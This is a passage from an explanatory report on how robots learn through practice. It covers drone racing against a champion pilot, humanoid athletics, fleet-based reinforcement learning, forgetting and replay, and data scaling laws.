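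Self-play goes back to Samuel's checkers program, which practiced against a copy of itself, and the company Skild has used it for robot football. Its weakness is that a policy can become good at beating one opponent but bad against others. For example, four drone-racing policies that trained together learned to avoid one another by taking different lines around the track. When each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average.

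A league avoids this by varying the opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the learning drone raced earlier versions of itself, with recent versions more likely to appear. Otherwise it raced policies from a fixed pool of 20, including four that optimized only lap time and ignored other drones. At first, the drone could neither see nor hit its opponents, and the gates were twice their normal size. The researchers then made the opponents solid and shrank the gates. They also simulated the downward wind from other drones' propellers. Training took about 27 hours on a single graphics card.

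In 64,000 simulated races between four drones, the league policy, which had learned to avoid other drones, averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, only slightly slower than the 4.93 seconds for policies that had trained alone. In separate simulated races with up to eight copies of the same policy, an average of 23% of the league drones crashed, against 78% of those that had trained alone. The policies that had trained alone still won the most races, so they might be the better choice if only winning counts.

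The researchers then raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. The course had seven gates, and each race lasted three laps. Race completion is the average share of the race a drone flew before crashing, not the share of races it finished.

| Race | Drone's best time | Schaepper's best time | Drone's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
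| Alone | 16.065 s | 17.109 s | 100% | 100% |
| One against one | 16.280 s | 17.087 s | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against him | 16.639 s | 25.776 s | 92% | 58% |

Geles and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure made Schaepper take more risks. He completed all ten of his solo runs, so he could fly the course safely, and he usually crashed when he was behind and trying to catch up. A losing pilot has good reason to gamble, and the drones were rarely behind him. His low completion rate therefore reflects his position in the races as much as his skill.

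The time difference is more convincing, because it also appeared when Schaepper flew alone. But it comes from one pilot, who raced one-on-one only five times. The drones also got their own and every other racer's position and speed from motion capture, while Schaepper had only the video in his goggles. The study shows that drones can race safely in traffic when they are given the exact positions of the other racers, but not that they could have beaten him if they had to rely on a camera, as the A2RL drones did.

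### Running and jumping

Humanoid robots have also beaten human records, though not in direct races against people. In April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by Honor, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record was 57:20, and the previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). About 40% of the robots navigated the course on their own, and people steered the rest by remote control. A remotely controlled robot finished first, in 48:19, but the scoring favored autonomous robots.

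Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning also needed people to help it up after it hit a barricade and fell near the end. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thought the race revealed more about the state of Chinese robot manufacturing than about any scientific advance. Lightning's long legs and liquid-cooling system came from its design rather than from practice.

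Four months later, at the World Humanoid Robot Games, robots ran 1,500 metres in 2:21.64, more than a minute faster than the human record of 3:26. The winning standing high jump rose from 0.96 metres in 2025 to 3.40 metres, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). A referee said many events relied on remote control in 2025 and more robots now competed autonomously, particularly in running, but he gave no figures. In Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026), the technical director of the robot that won the 100 metres credited its progress to better hardware, such as stronger and faster joints.

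The relay was much less impressive. Only one team completed the 4×100 metres, in 4 minutes 11 seconds, averaging the speed of a brisk walk. At the winning 100-metre pace, it would have taken about 35 seconds. A team member said one of the biggest challenges was passing the baton, because large robots running preset paths in a narrow lane could easily collide.

The Games also had 21 events based on ordinary work. In the home event, robots had to tidy up, handle clothes, and return to a task after responding to a new instruction that interrupted it. Robots from the company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events without remote control. No people competed, so these results compare the robots only with each other.

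### Why these skills came first

The drones and Ace worked in conditions that suit reinforcement learning very well. The score was clear, so the engineers could easily turn it into a reward. A simulator could reproduce the task closely enough for the robots to practice easily in simulation, since a ball or a drone in the air is much easier to simulate than a crumpled shirt. The setting also hardly changed. A table tennis table is always the same size, and the Delft drone located itself by looking for square gates in known places. Bahnam and colleagues point out that human pilots adapt to gates of other shapes without any training.

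Better sensors helped too. Ace had twelve special cameras, and the Zurich drones had motion capture. The drones in Abu Dhabi were limited to roughly what a pilot sees, and they won one year and lost the next. Better sensors are an advantage and there is no reason to exclude them, but a robot can only use them where somebody has installed them, and a household robot can't bring a room full of tracking cameras to every house it cleans.

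Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, calls a related weakness the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can practice a flip or a kung-fu routine very quickly in simulation, but it then performs like a blindfolded gymnast who has memorized the moves. Hindustan Times explains that the routine looks superb until a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way, and then the robot falls.

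This is why a backflip is weak evidence of general ability. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that do acrobatics still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A backflip on a flat floor depends mainly on the robot's own body, which its makers can model accurately. Picking up a glass also depends on how heavy, slippery and full it is, which the robot has to find out while handling it. People find the backflip harder, so they tend to assume that a robot that can do one can also pick up a glass.

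Other robot champions can handle surprises, but only within the one task they perform. Ace returned balls that had clipped the net, although such balls are rare and hard to simulate. The Delft drone once finished the course with half its camera images corrupted. At the Games, a robot in the 400 metres tripped over a fallen rival, regained its balance and finished the race.

Engineers can prepare a robot for more kinds of surprises by adding random obstacles to the simulator, as long as they know what to add. Al Shehhi's team had trained its drone with disturbances before the Abu Dhabi final, but she said that they still discovered some problems only after a real race.

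## Experiments in which robots practise real tasks

Cloth and cardboard are much harder to simulate than balls and drones, so several teams have let robots practise on real materials. Between 2016 and 2018, Google had groups of robot arms practise picking up objects. In one of these projects, QT-Opt, the arms collected attempts while separate computers trained the policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) counts QT-Opt among the foundations of today's robot fleets. A grasp is short, and it is easy to check whether the gripper is holding something. In recent experiments, robots start from large pretrained models and practise jobs that can take minutes.

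### How Recap works

The orange T-shirt results came from Recap, a method Amin and colleagues published in November 2025. Demonstrations and fine-tuning first give the robot a policy that succeeds often enough for the robot to learn from practice.

The robot then attempts the task repeatedly. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong, and Recap treats everything the expert does as a good example. But taking over halfway through a task is disruptive, and even an expert cannot use it to fix subtle problems such as general slowness. The researchers therefore use corrections mainly for large mistakes and rely on the robot's practice for finer improvements.

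Next, the value function trains on all the attempts so far, and its estimates show which movements helped. Suppose the robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at a bad angle. This may only cause trouble later, when the robot tries to lock the basket into the espresso machine. If the value function has learned that such grips tend to lead to failure, its estimate drops at the moment of the grip, which identifies the grip as the mistake rather than the later fumbling.

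Finally, the policy trains on all the attempts, with each stretch labeled as better or worse than expected. Each round restarts from the pretrained model because the researchers found that this helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

Practice more than doubled throughput on two of the hardest tasks, making double espressos and folding mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For laundry, the researchers measured performance on a button-up shirt, with a limit of 500 seconds. Final success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except mixed laundry. In their announcement of the work, Amin and colleagues wrote that the espresso success rate also more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with the halved failure rate, which implies that the robot already succeeded around 80% of the time or more before practice. The two statements may refer to different starting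 models.

Box assembly took more practice. The robot had ten minutes to fold a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, label it and stack it in a crate. In each of two rounds, it made 600 attempts alone and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second. The final policy folded and labeled the box in about 90% of attempts, and most of its failures came from running out of time. It also assembled 59 boxes that a chocolate factory used as packaging.

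The learning method mattered as well as the experience. Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same T-shirt and shorts data, but neither improved much on the policy the robots started practising with.

### Ninety-six robots learning one task

Recap's corrections need an expert for every robot that might go wrong, which becomes expensive with a large fleet. In October 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI reported a method that needs no corrections once practice begins. *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers five tasks for a two-armed robot: putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, screwing parts of a stool together, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

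People first trained a policy for each task with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised alone, all using the same policy, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Every successful attempt went into a shared library.

When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended and searched the library for similar moments in successful attempts. It kept the ten closest matches, added a second of movement before and after each, and made the policy more likely to train on them. For example, if one robot knocked the lid off the phone box, the policy would then train more on occasions when other robots had put the lid on properly.

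The policy never copied a failed movement, and the method needed no value function. The robots received an updated policy after every 500 training steps and carried on practicing.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task, dividing the trials between two robots that had not taken part in the practice. The table gives the success rates. The Recap column shows results for the researchers' own version of that method, and the last column shows results for six people who did the tasks by teleoperation, with 20 attempts each.

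| Task | Robots practicing | Demonstrations only | After corrections | After fleet practice | Recap | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

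Most of the phone-packing policy's improvement came from human corrections, which raised its success rate from 1.7% to 79.2%. Practice then made it reliable, cutting failures from 25 in 120 attempts to 2 in 120. The flower policy had almost no room to improve, so its result is weak evidence for or against practice. The two test robots were the same model as the others, so the tests show that the skill carries over to another robot of that model, but not whether it carries over to a different kind of robot.

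Larger fleets generally did better. The success rate for phone packing was 50.8% with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. With 4 or 8 robots, practice lowered the success rate from its starting level of 79.2%. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures. The improvement from 64 robots to 96, from 6 failures in 120 to 2, could easily be luck, but the overall trend is too strong to be luck.

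Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a bigger fleet also meant more data. The experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more attempts. One robot practising for 96 times as long might do as well, or it might do worse because it learned the quirks of its own arms and table.

Practice could also make a policy worse if details of the method were wrong. In a test with 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7% with the search for relevant successes, but only 64.2%, well below its starting point, when it trained on all the successes equally. Making the effect of old searches fade faster lowered the result to 70.8%, also below the starting point. A company that simply let its robots copy their own successes might end up with worse robots.

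The 96-robot run took less than eight hours, including a lunch break for the operators. The robots made 9,834 attempts in about 660 robot-hours, or 82 eight-hour days for a single robot. A fault interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults. The researchers estimated from the logs that stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after each fault would have reduced the number of attempts by about 14%.

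Fleet practice beat Recap by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but the comparison was uneven. Recap got a single round of practice and a smaller value function trained separately for each task. For phone packing, it also had only 458 new attempts to learn from, less than a twentieth as many as the fleet collected. A second round of practice might have helped Recap, since the success rate of Amin and colleagues' box-folding robot rose in both rounds. The study is good evidence that pooled practice works, but it doesn't show which method would improve robots more given the same experience.

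### Faster than the people who taught them

The fleet policies also beat the average human operator on all five tasks, but the operators varied a lot. On phone packing, the worst succeeded 5 times out of 20 and the best two succeeded 19 times each. Two operators assembled the stool successfully every time, while the robots managed 93.3%. The policies were therefore about as good as the best operators. All the operators were controlling a robot's arms, however, and most adults would presumably pack a phone much better with their own hands.

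*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) focuses on speed, which success rates don't measure. The robots practised four tasks that need great precision: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a network cable and plugging in a charger. A large pretrained model could do most of each task but often slowed down or failed in the 5 to 20 seconds that needed the most precision.

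Retraining a model with billions of adjustable numbers is slow and takes a lot of data, so the researchers froze the large model and trained small networks alongside it. One network compressed the large model's internal picture of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". Another used this list to adjust the movements the large model proposed, and a third estimated how well the adjusted movements would turn out. A penalty kept the adjustments small, so the robot refined a reasonable movement instead of searching for one from scratch.

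The robots needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task and then made 400 to 1,000 practice attempts. The attempts produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other overhead. On the hardest part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The robots were already fairly reliable at the network cable and charger tasks, and practice mainly made them faster, up to three times as fast on the hardest part.

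After practising with the network cable, the robot made half of its insertions faster than the fastest demonstration by an expert operator. Before practice, it would approach the port, back off, adjust and try again, sometimes several times. Afterwards, it pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the plug, a movement nobody had shown it.

This is the clearest case here of a robot outdoing its teachers through practice. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy to copy the human corrections from the same practice. That policy succeeded about as often but gained much less speed, as one would expect from copying. But the result covers only a few seconds of one task, and the screw-driving robot still failed about a third of the time.

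The fleet researchers also tested RL Token, which scored an average of 12.3 points below fleet practice. But they gave it only 30 to 100 attempts per task, on a single robot.

Practice has also made robots faster at factory work. In June 2026 the robot maker Humanoid described its reinforcement learning system in *KinetIQ Ascend*. One robot learned to pick steel bearing rings out of a bin and put them on a conveyor. Practice raised its throughput by 42%, and Humanoid reported that it worked at 1.5 times the speed of the human demonstrations. Success rates rose from 80% to 98% for a second robot, which took items from a cluttered container and handed them to a person, and from 78% to 99% for a third, which lifted containers with both arms. The company says these results took only days of robot time.

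Humanoid also found that a robot's results can improve for reasons unrelated to learning. In one run, the robot's average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But the company had used the original policy for about a tenth of the attempts, and that policy's reward rose just as much. Evidently the task had become easier and practice had contributed nothing. Humanoid says it measured all its reported gains against an old policy running at the same time, which is a good precaution for any experiment that compares a robot's performance from one week to the next.

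The company aims for a 99.9% success rate at human speed or better. It believes that more robot time alone will get it there, because the method reaches 100% in simulation and the real robots have followed the same curve so far. That is encouraging, but the last failures will probably come from rare events that a simulator leaves out. Going from 99% to 99.9% also means eliminating nine out of ten remaining failures. To be about 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the company would need roughly 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. A robot that repeats its task thousands of times a day could complete this test within a few days.

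Amin and colleagues predict more cautiously that practice could perfect robots' behavior, "perhaps allowing them to eventually attain superhuman performance". In their own experiments, they compare the robot with earlier versions of itself. The experiments that do include people compare robots with people operating robots, who are much easier to outperform than a skilled worker using both hands.

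### What people still had to do

In these experiments, people still chose the tasks, arranged the objects, decided what counted as success and recorded the demonstrations. For phone packing, the manuals, cables and chargers sat in racks, and the robot had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Finding a phone under the papers on an ordinary desk would be a different problem.

Judging and resetting also take a lot of labor. During the 96-robot run, the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators together had to judge an attempt and prepare a new one every 2.5 seconds on average. They no longer had to demonstrate the right movement, which takes more skill, but their work still grew with the number of attempts.

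A robot could do some of the judging itself. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to copy demonstrations and to predict how many steps remained until the task was done. During practice, this prediction replaced the human judge. The robot earned a reward when the predicted number of steps fell, and the task counted as finished when the number got close to zero. A fleet of robots could then practise with very little supervision.

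*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* tested real and simulated robots, using a base model with 3 billion adjustable numbers. Combining demonstrations with practice gave higher success rates than demonstrations alone and needed less data. However, the model's standard for a finished task may be wrong. Practice would then make the robot better at meeting a faulty standard, like the tidying robot that pushes everything under the bed.

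When a robot is hard to control, the people correcting it can be poor teachers. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid with dexterous hands. When the robot was about to fail, a supervisor paused it, and an operator wearing a virtual reality headset tried to match its posture before taking over. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back before making any progress.

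Recap would treat the whole correction as good behavior. The ROVE researchers instead split each correction into a clumsy first part and the recovery that followed. They grouped the first part with the failure, so the value function credited only the recovery. They also trained the value function on videos of people doing the tasks, which include many more recoveries than the robot's own attempts do.

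Over three rounds of practice and human corrections, the robot went from erasing 9 of 20 marks on a whiteboard to erasing 16, and from putting bread in a toaster in 17 of 30 attempts to 26 of 30. These tests were small, but the results were consistent across both tasks. A policy that copied all the corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations, so human corrections help only if the learning method can separate good corrections from bad ones.

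Practice on real hardware can also break things, since the robot has to try movements that may not work. Robots made by the company Humanoid have a sensor that measures the force on the wrist. When the force passes a limit, the robot stops and quickly plays its last movements in reverse. The attempt ends without the reward for success, so the robot learns to avoid such forces. The company saw fewer of these stops as training went on. This protects the robot from many expensive mistakes, but it would do little to save a glass that the robot had dropped.

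### Whether practice on one task helps with others

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't show whether practising one task helps a robot learn another, for example whether a robot that has practised packing phones will learn to assemble a stool any faster. The fleet researchers trained a separate policy for each of their five tasks, and Amin and colleagues also used a separate fine-tuned policy for each task.

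There is some evidence that the benefits of practice extend to closely related skills. Humanoid found that a robot that practised picking up one object also got better at picking up objects it had not practised on. In its summary, the company says the robots had never seen these objects in training, but in the technical account it says only that the objects were not used in the reinforcement learning, so they may have appeared in the demonstrations. The company also found that practising only the hardest part of a task improved performance on the whole task, because the robot kept its ability to do the rest.

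Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues went further and reported that their robots acquired new skills well beyond anything in the demonstrations. The researchers credit this to combining practice with a model pretrained on web data. But the robots learned these skills by practising them, so the result doesn't show that practising one skill helps with another.

To test whether experience builds general skill in robots, as it does in people, researchers could give two robots the same pretrained model and let only one of them practise ten tasks. Both would then learn an eleventh task, and the researchers would count the demonstrations and attempts each needed. If the experienced robot needed far fewer, its practice would have built general skill.

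If each new task needed just as much practice, robots could still learn a wide range of tasks, but the robot time and human work would add up. At 660 robot-hours per task, a fleet of 1,000 robots working round the clock could practise 1,000 tasks in about four weeks. People would first have to use demonstrations and corrections to bring each of the 1,000 policies to a reasonable standard. Then, at the rate of the phone-packing run, they would have to judge and reset almost ten million attempts.

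## Whether what a robot learns lasts and adds up

A company could give each task its own policy, as the fleet researchers did, so no skill would interfere with another. But a household robot would need a huge collection of policies and a way of choosing among them, and none would benefit from what the others had learned. The alternative is one network that keeps learning for years. But learning a new task can erase skills it learned earlier, and long training can reduce its ability to learn anything new.

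### How a new task erases an old one

A network stores all its skills in the same numbers. Training on towels changes those numbers to reduce errors with towels, and nothing in the towel data would show if the robot got worse at hanging up a cup. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught a large vision-language-action model five one-armed tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations of each. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some steps. The table compares the model's final scores with the scores of models trained on a single task or on all five together.

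| Task, in order of learning | Alone | All together | In sequence | In sequence, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 97.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 33.3 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 92 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 95 | 85 | 95 |

After the plain sequence, the robot averaged 31.4 and could no longer even pick up the cup. Experience replay, the remedy in the last column, mixes saved demonstrations of old tasks into the training for each new one. With about a fifth of the training drawn from old tasks, the average was 97.2. Results were similar on five two-armed tasks, with averages of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

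When the researchers alternated all ten tasks, they had to replay more data, especially from the two-armed tasks, because one-armed training suppressed the idle arm's movements. The average loss on earlier tasks was then 2.7 points.

Replay also beat training on all five tasks together for the same number of steps. With one arm, most of the difference came from the button task, which the jointly trained model learned badly. With two arms, replay did better on every task, so the result is probably not due to chance.

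New one-armed tasks also scored over 11 points higher, on average, than the same tasks learned alone, mostly because of the towel task. This is some evidence that one skill can help with another, which the practice experiments did not test. But the robot learned from demonstrations rather than practice, and the scores may have risen mainly because it was getting used to its own arms and cameras.

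### Whether large pretrained models forget less

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared large pretrained models with small policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Each model learned ten tasks in turn. When the researchers saved 20% of the data from earlier tasks to replay during later training, success on those earlier tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points on average for the two large models, and by 13 to 25 points for three small ones. With only 2% saved, the large models lost 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

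Without replay, the large models lost 56 to 76 points. Pretraining therefore makes replay much more effective but doesn't replace it. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test without replay, in which a large model learned 125 simulated kitchen tasks in four phases. Success on the 65 tasks from the first phase fell from 41.5% to 13.9% after the model learned 20 more tasks, and to 10.6% by the end of the fourth phase.

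Much of a lost skill seems to remain in the network. One of Liu and colleagues' large models regained its best earlier performance with 6% to 11% of the original training. A small policy usually had to train for longer than it had the first time. But the retraining used all the original demonstrations, so someone would have to keep them. The robot also could not do the task until someone noticed the problem.

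Robots may lose less of their earlier skill when they learn new tasks by practice than when they copy demonstrations. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large models by reinforcement learning in simulation, without replaying data from earlier tasks. They left the original network fixed and trained only a small set of added numbers, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Average losses on earlier tasks stayed below 2 points, and the model also kept its skills well over a sequence of 30 tasks. On one set of tasks, the loss was 79 points when the researchers switched to copying demonstrations, and 41 points when they kept reinforcement learning but trained the whole network.

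Their explanation is that a demonstration can push the policy toward an action it would almost never choose, which takes a large change to the network. Reinforcement learning only raises or lowers the probability of actions the policy already tries, so it changes the network gradually.

Size helps because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. In d dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a network with a million adjustable numbers. A change that helps one task may therefore hardly affect the others. On Hu and colleagues' measure of interference, which runs from 0 to 1, the large model scored 0.02 and a small one 0.16. But size alone is not enough, because real tasks don't change a network in random directions, and the 79-point loss happened in the large model.

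The models in these tests succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts before practice, so the experiment is good evidence that a robot can improve many skills without losing them, but weaker evidence that it can keep learning new ones. Practice also raised success on unpractised tasks by 3 to 6 percentage points.

There is less evidence for reinforcement learning on physical robots. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026), a robot learned four new tasks one after another. Its success rate on the first fell from 85% to 70%, and on the third from 100% to 95%. These losses are far smaller than the collapse Zhu's group saw with plain copying, but if a robot lost 15 points on a task every time it learned three more, it would soon be unreliable at its older tasks.

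### Skills that survive only in familiar scenes

Most tests of forgetting put the robot back in the scenes it trained on. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO experiment with replay, then changed the lighting, the camera angle, the robot's starting position and other details. The model forgot almost nothing in the original scenes, but in the altered ones its success on old tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks, and often reached about zero after the model learned one or two more tasks.

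The altered scenes were harder from the start, and this loss added to that difficulty. It probably happened because the saved demonstrations all came from the original scenes, so replay protected the skill only there. The researchers found that the network's internal numbers still encoded the positions of objects in the altered scenes, but in a form that a readout trained on the original scenes could not use. Brief retraining might therefore restore the skill, as it did for Liu's group, but Ruiz's group did not try it.

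The study tested one model in simulation, with one training run per set of tasks. It still weakens the case that replay has solved forgetting, because homes change all the time, and a robot that can no longer load the dishwasher after someone moves the table has not really kept the skill.

### What the remedies cost

Replay needs little extra training. Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 training steps for each new task instead of 4,000. Storage is a bigger problem if the store has a fixed size. Theirs held 100 one-armed demonstrations, so after five tasks each had 20, and after 100 tasks each would have one. With one saved demonstration per task, the average loss over five tasks was about 9 points, compared with 81 when none were saved. This is surprisingly good, but it may not hold for 100 tasks.

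A company can avoid training a model on tasks one after another by periodically retraining one shared model on all the data, then sending the result to its whole fleet. This approach requires all the old data and much more computing. At 4,000 steps per task, retraining from scratch after each of 100 new tasks would take about 20 million steps, compared with half a million for replay. Retraining after every tenth task would take 2.2 million, but customers would have to wait for the next retraining to get new skills.

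Separate modules prevent forgetting because each task has its own parameters. One of Hu and colleagues' models has 7 billion parameters, and a module adds about 100 million. A hundred such modules would add 10 billion, more than the model itself has. What is learned in one module also doesn't carry over to the others, and in these experiments separate modules didn't improve performance on unpractised tasks. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a compromise that freezes the main network and uses a limited amount of replay.

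Merging skills into one network after they are learned separately can also lower their success rate. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), separate policies for 25 simulated tasks succeeded 81.6% of the time on average. The average was 76.5% for one network trained on all the tasks together and 68.6% for one that combined the separate policies in stages.

### Losing the ability to learn

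Another remedy penalizes changes to the numbers that matter most for old tasks. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the penalty lowered the final success rate from 81% to 66% because it also made new tasks harder to learn.

Networks can become worse at learning even without such a penalty. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. Its causes are still unclear. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it depends significantly on how much random variation the policy adds to its actions. A robot needs some of that variation to discover better movements, so the amount that suits its current task may affect how well it learns later ones.

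Large robot models have so far shown little sign of losing plasticity. Across Zhu and colleagues' ten-task sequence, the model scored an average of 8.7 points higher on new tasks than when it learned each one alone. But ten tasks are far fewer than a robot might have to learn over years of work. In the kitchen simulation, success on newly learned tasks fell from 24.5% in the second phase to 4.3% in the fourth, but the tasks also got longer with each phase, so the drop may not reflect any loss of plasticity.

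A company can avoid much of the risk by training a fresh pretrained model on the accumulated data each time, as Amin and colleagues did in each round of Recap. The recordings, rather than the network, then preserve the experience.

### Lessons kept outside the network

A robot can also learn without any change to its network, by keeping written lessons or using better control software. *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXP, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The model receives camera images, issues one movement command and uses the result to choose the next. A planner divides the task into steps. An experience module compares what the robot tried with what happened and writes down lessons, noting when each one applies and what evidence supports it. Before the next movement, the module turns the relevant lessons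 into short advice.

In one task, the robot had to pick up bread with tongs but could not see their tips. On its first attempt, it took 333 seconds to start turning the tongs for a better view. The system then saved a lesson about checking the tips. On the next two attempts, the robot took 88 and 83 seconds to start moving the camera on its free wrist to look at them.

LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 trials, three on each of 12 real tasks. The same model succeeded in 19 with only its record of recent actions and results, and in 2 without that record. Most of the improvement therefore came from remembering what had just happened, and the four extra successes could be luck. A test on three tasks gives better evidence that the stored lessons help, because the robot completed 24 of 27 steps with them and 12 without them.

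LEXP never managed to sweep up debris or fold a towel. Its lessons are limited to what the model can put into words, and Polanyi argued that people also have tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. A robot can store a reminder to check its grip as a sentence, but a sentence may be a poor way to store the feel of cloth slipping.

Lessons can also take the form of software. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes coding agents that build a library of robot tools and revise it from one attempt to the next. In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a coding model rewrite the program that decides when to follow a robot's policy and when to override it. The coding model studied recordings of failures, changed the program and ran the same training tasks again. The system kept a change only if the results improved, and it ran for at most five rounds.

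Across ten combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in unseen scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on unseen tasks, with partial credit given on one benchmark. The biggest gain came where the original policy kept the gripper open at every step and never succeeded. The new program did not use that policy. It found objects with vision tools and moved the arm directly, and it succeeded 87.5% of the time in unseen scenes. But where the policy had already trained on a benchmark of kitchen tasks, success in unseen scenes stayed at about 28%.

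Some of the programs also kept their own records. For each successful grasp, one program recorded how far down the object the fingers had closed, as a fraction of the object's height. It then used that fraction on new objects. This kind of lesson can carry over from a carrot to an eggplant, and a person can read and correct it.

Software can still get worse as it accumulates changes. Wu and colleagues developed one program for several robots. In unseen tests with one of the arms, it succeeded 45.8% of the time after the first revision but 24.0% after the last. The average across all the robots rose, so the later changes may have improved results for the others while worsening them for that arm. All these tests were in simulation, and most involved simple picking and placing.

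### Learning over months of work

The robot maker AgiBot is trying to make deployment part of training. *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* describes how AgiBot trains its GO-2 model first on general data and then for particular jobs, and uses data from working robots in later training. GO-2's successor, GO-3, continues this attempt.

AgiBot has also described SOP, a system that trains a fleet of robots while they work. In the company's experiments, three hours of the robots' own experience improved performance by about 30%, while another 80 hours of human demonstrations improved it by about 4%, probably because the model had learned most of what demonstrations could teach it. When AgiBot moved robots to unfamiliar places, their success rate and throughput fell, then recovered after a few hours of training. This adaptation is useful, but it isn't evidence that the robots would still work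 as well in the places they had left.

The *Physical AI* survey points out that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while a deployed robot has to work for days and cope with flat batteries, lost network connections and changing surroundings. The 13-hour espresso run tested only endurance, because the robot was not learning new tasks at the same time. The sequences of 10, 30 or 125 tasks tested retention, but none of those experiments followed a working robot for months as its gripper wore down and its owners rearranged the furniture.

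A direct test would let a robot learn new jobs for six months and retest the same set of earlier skills every week, in both familiar and rearranged rooms. Comparing it with an identical robot that stopped learning on the first day would show how much of any decline came from wear rather than forgetting.

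## How performance grows with more data

Even a robot that never forgot anything would need enough experience to reach human skill. Researchers try to estimate how much by fitting scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. If such a formula held far beyond the tested range, a company could calculate how many hours of recordings its robots needed to make as few mistakes as people. Robots have improved with more data in every major study so far, but the amount needed for high reliability remains very uncertain.

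### How to read a scaling curve

The usual form is a power law. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a robotics company's announcement from November 2025, writes it as

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. To measure the error, researchers give the model a moment from a recording it did not train on and calculate how far its proposed movement is from the recorded one. Ten times the data divides the error by 10^α, so the error falls faster when α is larger.

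The longest curve of this kind comes from the company Dyna Robotics. In August 2026 it described DYNA-2, a world-action model, in versions trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of first-person video of people doing things like cooking and tidying. The company then tested how well each version predicted robots' movements on 39 tasks, although none had trained on any robot data. With D in hours, gmagazine's summary of the technical report gives the result as

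error = 0.306 × D^(−0.0713)

Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.0713), or about 0.85, which cuts it by about 15%. Halving the error takes about 17,000 times as much data, so a dataset of a million hours would have to grow to about 17 billion hours.

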